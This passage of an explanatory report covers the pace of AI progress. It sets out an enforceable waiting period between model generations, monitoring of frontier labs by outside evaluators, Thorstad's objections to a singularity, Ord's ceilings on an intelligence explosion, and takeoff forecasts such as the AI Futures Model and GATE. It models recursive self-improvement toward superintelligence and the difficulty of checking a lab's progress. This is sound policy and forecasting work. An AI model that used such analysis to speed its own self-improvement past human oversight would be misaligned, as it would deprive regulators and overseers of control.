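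A national law could bind all American companies but not Chinese ones. Suppose a Chinese developer is nine months behind, both sides would otherwise move at the same speed, and each American generation takes six months. With a 90-day wait after every generation, the Americans would move at two-thirds of their normal speed, and the Chinese developer would catch up in 27 months. The United States could therefore wait a few times, but it would lose its lead if it kept waiting after every generation.

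According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei replies that the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three export-control bills and wants to negotiate with China on safety at the same time. The White House took a small step in that direction in September by agreeing to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But the countries can't use a hotline to verify that they are both obeying a speed limit, and export controls may make China less willing to accept one.

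### How would anyone check?

To enforce a 90-day wait, inspectors would need to know when a model became much stronger than its predecessor and when it first helped with research. Both events happen inside the company. Amodei therefore wants independent evaluators to have the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that evaluators track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its compute.

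The METR assessment shows that access solves only part of the problem. METR says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. If experts with weeks of access can't agree on the pace of progress, a regulator would struggle to prove that a company had exceeded a speed limit. A wait would be somewhat easier to enforce, because records can show when staff started using a model.

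### What existing laws require

The strongest US state laws are about transparency and safety procedures. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November that the act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

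None of these requirements sets a waiting period, a maximum pace or a capability limit. The sponsors seem to think the laws are insufficient. In a September appeal from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind the three strongest state laws called on companies to coordinate on the pace of AI development, which they thought was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

Legislation also takes time. Epoch's line rises by about 21 points between July 2026, when Illinois's governor signed the state's law, and the start of 2028. Any law that names a fixed score or perplexity could be out of date before it takes effect, so legislators would have to let a regulator adjust the number.

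### Policies that speed AI up

Governments can also speed up AI progress by subsidising data centres, approving power plants faster or removing safety rules. In 2025, some US politicians tried to block state regulation of AI without passing any federal rules to replace it. Amodei opposed the attempt.

Spending more on training compute raises capability slowly, because capability depends on the logarithm of compute. By the formula used earlier, doubling the compute for a training run gives a one-time gain of about 3 ECI points, or 11 weeks of progress at the current pace. A single 90-day delay lowers the score by about 3.5 points compared with no delay. A government that paid for twice as much training compute but also required one 90-day delay would leave the score almost the same as if it had done neither.

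Compute for experiments could matter more. Greenblatt's rule of thumb is that doubling that compute makes software progress about 37 percent faster, at least until ideas get harder to find. A compute subsidy that looks like ordinary industrial policy could therefore strengthen the feedback loop that a waiting period is meant to restrain.

Sharing models may speed up the followers more than the leaders. Willison describes another open letter from July, which defended open-weight models, which anyone can download. Its supporters argued that building on other people's work has long driven innovation. Anthropic didn't sign it, and Amodei warned that such models could help attackers and authoritarian governments, though Anthropic says it has never called for a ban. Developers can't recall an open-weight model once they have released it, and a rule that made companies wait before using it for research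 would be almost impossible to enforce.

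## How far and how fast could an acceleration go?

If AI starts to speed up its own development, the acceleration will end at some point even if nobody deliberately stops it. It could stall within months, with AI barely ahead of the best human experts, or continue for years and take AI far beyond them. Davidson and Houlden (2025) expect something in between. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, but only about a 20 percent chance that they would compress more than ten.

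### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks a singularity is unlikely on the current evidence. By a singularity he means machines becoming many times more intelligent than the cleverest human within years or months. Harris's *Summary* sets out the four main objections from Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*.

Thorstad expects research to get harder as people use up the easy discoveries. From 1971 to 2014, the capacity of computer chips doubled about every two years, but only because companies kept putting more people and money into chip research. By one leading estimate, the productivity of that research fell 18-fold.

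The same figures can also support the case for an explosion. Capacity doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Capacity therefore doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. That makes r about 5, well above the threshold of 1 at which a fully automated research loop accelerates. Building factories would make a real chip loop slow, but diminishing returns alone wouldn't keep it from accelerating.

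Bottlenecks are harder to dismiss, because AI progress depends on better search, computation, storage and many smaller components, and one that improves slowly can hold up all the others. The obvious candidate for a bottleneck is compute for experiments, and nobody has settled how easily extra research labour can replace it. As with the weakest links in the economy, though, a bottleneck rules out a sharp acceleration only if it takes up a large share of the work and AI can't find a way around it.

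Thorstad also points to physical and financial limits, since fitting more transistors into the same space keeps getting harder and more expensive. But software can improve without new chips. Forethought cites OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

There may be plenty of room left to make AI training more efficient. By a common but rough estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ in its first 30 years. Training GPT-6 Astra took about 900 times as many, if the outside estimate is right. This comparison ignores whatever evolution built into the brain, and the brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

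Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites the linear gains that Thompson and colleagues found in chess, Go and weather prediction.

This objection depends on which scale is used. For example, a linear rise in chess ratings is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A feedback loop also depends on how fast AI can do research, whatever its score on an intelligence scale. The objection does count against predictions that machines will be a thousand times smarter than people, because they have no meaning without an agreed scale.

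Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the arguments for a singularity. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed that roughly constant design effort had doubled the capacity of computer systems every 18 months. If so, a more intelligent designer could double it faster, and the next one faster still. But the chip figures show that the effort was far from constant.

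Harris adds that Thorstad accuses Chalmers of confusing intelligence with the ability to design things. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design the first computer. This is a good reason to doubt that each designer in a long chain would produce a more intelligent one. It is a weaker objection to a few years of very fast progress, which would need the feedback to stay strong for only a few rounds.

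### Six ceilings

Ord lists six levels at which an intelligence explosion could run out of room.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there |
|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments and can't predict every chaotic system |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it is slow |
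| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its compute |
| Training data | The data lack some kinds of knowledge, such as skills that nobody can put into words |
| The first system | Limitations in the AI that starts the process could stall it before any other ceiling |

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop well before producing something all-knowing or perfectly rational, and that two explosions could stop at different levels. People sometimes expect such a result because they assume that only the first ceiling matters. The data ceiling may be the nearest one in fields like medicine.

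A simple equation for growth under a ceiling is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is capability, k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The second term hardly matters at first. When A is 1 percent of K, growth is only 1 percent slower than it would be without a ceiling. At half of K, it is half as fast, and at K it stops. The result is an S-curve, and Ord suggests that super-exponential growth could run out in a similar way.

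### From one straight line to a steeper one

Ord expects generation times to stop getting shorter before AI reaches any of these ceilings. If each generation multiplies capability by about the same factor, growth would go through four phases. The table gives an example in which every generation doubles the efficiency of AI. Generations take 12 months while people do the research. After that, each one takes 80 percent as long as the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The ceiling is 100 million times the starting efficiency.

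| Phase | Time per doubling | Length of phase | Efficiency at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-paced exponential | 12 months | 24 months | 4 |
| Super-exponential | Falls from 9.6 months to 1 | 44 months | About 8,000 |
| Faster exponential | 1 month | 7 months | About 1 million |
| Plateau | Gets longer and longer | No end | Approaches 100 million |

In the last phase, efficiency takes almost seven months to rise from 1 percent of the ceiling to 50 percent, and another seven to reach 99 percent.

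The ceiling has little effect on how soon AI reaches levels well below it. At one doubling a month, raising the ceiling a thousandfold would add only ten months to the time needed to reach it. The minimum generation time matters much more. If each generation took at least three months, efficiency would reach a million in about 95 months instead of 75.

Both exponential phases would look like straight lines on the ECI, so steady linear progress could come before an explosion or after its super-exponential phase. In this example, the second line would be 12 times as steep as the first.

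### The time it takes to train a new model

Forethought suggested that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the training of new models, which takes months. In 2025, Davidson estimated that retraining would lengthen an acceleration by only about 20 percent, or by more if the acceleration were extremely fast.

The faster the doublings in efficiency speed up, the more of each doubling a company would have to use to shorten training at the same rate, leaving less to improve the model. In the earlier example with an r of 1.2, each doubling took 93 percent as long as the one before. By a rough calculation, shortening training to match would use about a tenth of each doubling. With an r of 3 and no duplicated effort, each doubling would take only 63 percent as long as the last, and matching that would use two-thirds of each doubling.

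The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, left retraining out of its forecasting model until summer 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the model now simulates the training of the leading AI system, which lowers the probability of a very fast "takeoff", the group's word for the period from automated research to superintelligence. The group says in a footnote that it may have missed other delays of this kind.

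### Davidson and Houlden's estimate

Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI can do all AI research, and assume that the supply of compute stays fixed. Their estimate has three main inputs:

- how much faster software progress becomes at that moment
- r, the returns to research
- how much software can still improve before it reaches its limits

They drew the inputs at random many times and counted how often each outcome occurred. A year of progress here means a year of total AI progress at the recent pace, including the part from more compute. Software has contributed roughly half of that total, so three years of progress from software alone requires about six years' worth of software improvement. If efficiency doubles every six months, that means 12 doublings, or a 4,000-fold gain. Ten years of progress requires 40 doublings, or about a trillion-fold gain.

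The limits of software therefore matter far more to the 20 percent estimate than to the 60 percent one, and they are the input with the weakest evidence. The researchers estimated them by asking various people how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the brain. One of the two researchers has accepted that the real uncertainty is much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

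### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and replaced the forecasting model behind it that December. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. AI automates coding, until it could replace a leading company's entire coding staff.
2. AI improves at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the group calls research taste, until it matches the best human researcher.
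3. AI does all the research and improves itself until it reaches superintelligence or stalls.

The model's main inputs are the supply of compute and human researchers, how quickly AI automates coding and gains research taste, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. In the model, an AI is superintelligent when its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over a typical professional, a much lower threshold than Chalmers's comparison with a mouse.

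With inputs chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the December model gave a 26 percent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 43 percent chance of doing so in under three. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

In this model, the speed of takeoff depends most on how fast research taste improves. At the median settings, if only research taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20 percent longer than the last. Doublings got shorter in 38 percent of the simulations. Compute also grows, so AI can reach superintelligence quickly even when research taste alone wouldn't produce an explosion.

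Evidence about research taste is thin and conflicting. Epoch AI found that models did badly at inventing a new training method. But Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, cites unpublished results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Real research directions rarely have such answers, so Epoch's test is probably the better guide for now.

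### The summer 2026 revision

The December model predicted the automation of coding from METR's time horizons. The summer version also uses revenue and, with the most weight, the speed-up that AI gives programmers. In the simplest form of this method, the speed-up minus 1 doubles at regular intervals, so

months left = D × log₂((S − 1) / (s − 1))

where s is today's speed-up, S is the speed-up at which AI could replace all the programmers, and D is the doubling time in months. The first row below uses the median inputs of Daniel Kokotajlo, the third forecaster. The other rows change one input at a time.

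| Inputs | Months until AI automates coding |
|---|---|
| Speed-up of 2 now and 20 at the end, doubling time of 5 months | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Speed-up of 32 at the end | 25 |
| Speed-up of 1.2 now | 33 |
| Speed-up of 1.04 now | 44 |

The two low figures for today's speed-up come from a METR study, though METR thinks they underestimate the speed-up because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. The result depends much more on today's speed-up and the doubling time than on the final threshold. If Cotra's tenfold estimate for research labour also held for coding, only about five months would be left.

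All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which makes him somewhat more confident. But he chose the inputs for all three, and the AI Futures Project concedes that its forecasters may have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views. Revenue is also an unreliable measure of capability, as OpenAI's stalled growth this autumn showed.

The revision moved the forecasts slightly earlier. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts at virtually all intellectual work is November 2028. His median for AI that matches the best AI researcher is a month later, even though the first kind of AI should already be able to do that, so the months are clearly not meant to be precise.

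Halstead gives a 60 percent chance that AI will automate coding by January 2030, and 80 percent by January 2035. The model's estimates were 70 and nearly 90 percent, which he considered overconfident. He also allowed for unknown delays by setting a minimum takeoff time of six months in a quarter of the simulations.

These forecasts came before GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and METR's assessment of Anthropic. In the summer model, the frontier was at an ECI of 161 and rising by 15 points a year, so it would have reached 174 around mid-2027. Fable 5.2 reached that score in November 2026. Changes in Epoch's scoring explain only a small part of the difference, so an updated model would probably give earlier dates, unless the November jump turns out to be a one-off.

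### Epoch's GATE

GATE, a model from Epoch AI, models AI development and economic growth together. It starts from an estimate, based on comparisons with the brain, of the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do everything people do. It then calculates how quickly developers will reach that level, given investment in compute, better algorithms and AI's growing help with research. With its median inputs, GATE gives a date of 2034, according to the AI Futures Project.

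The answer depends heavily on the compute requirement. If each year compute grows 4.3-fold and algorithms become six times as efficient, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by about eight and a half months, and a thousandfold error moves it by about two years. If either grew more slowly, the same error would move the date further. An earlier model by Davidson, which used the same approach, originally gave 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s.

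GATE also models the period after AI has automated its own research, but its developers don't claim that it does this well. It is therefore more useful for estimating when an acceleration might start than for estimating how fast it would go.

### Why the forecasts disagree

| Forecast | Question | Answer | Main source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | How much progress would software alone bring in a year, once AI does all AI research? | More than 3 years' worth: 60%; more than 10: 20% | r and the limits of software |
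| Eli Lifland, December 2025 | How long from automated coding to superintelligence? | Under 1 year: 30%; under 3 years: 60% | Research taste |
| Kokotajlo, summer 2026 | When will AI match top experts at virtually all intellectual work? | Median: November 2028 | Current coding speed-up and how fast it grows |
| Halstead, summer 2026 | When will AI automate coding? | By January 2030: 60%; by January 2035: 80% | Current coding speed-up and how fast it grows |
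| GATE, median inputs | When will AI be able to do everything people do? | 2034 | Compute requirement |

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasts answer different questions. Davidson and Houlden start counting when AI can do all AI research, while Lifland starts earlier, when people may still be choosing the experiments. Both give a figure of 60 percent, but Lifland's covers three years and allows compute to keep growing. At the pace Epoch currently measures, three years of progress would add only about 42 points to the ECI, and nobody knows whether that would be enough for superintelligence.

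The structure of a model can matter as much as the data. When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* model, one version of the forecast put superhuman coding five years later than before. About two of those years came from correcting the estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. The old model hadn't properly allowed for ideas getting harder to find. Experiment compute, slower growth in computing and staff, and new estimates of other inputs each added about a year.

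*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then used new evidence to move the forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two share a model and most of their evidence, so the remaining two-year gap comes largely from judgement. The group estimates that real progress has so far been 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*.

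The group's dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but doesn't predict, the American and Chinese governments deliberately delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.
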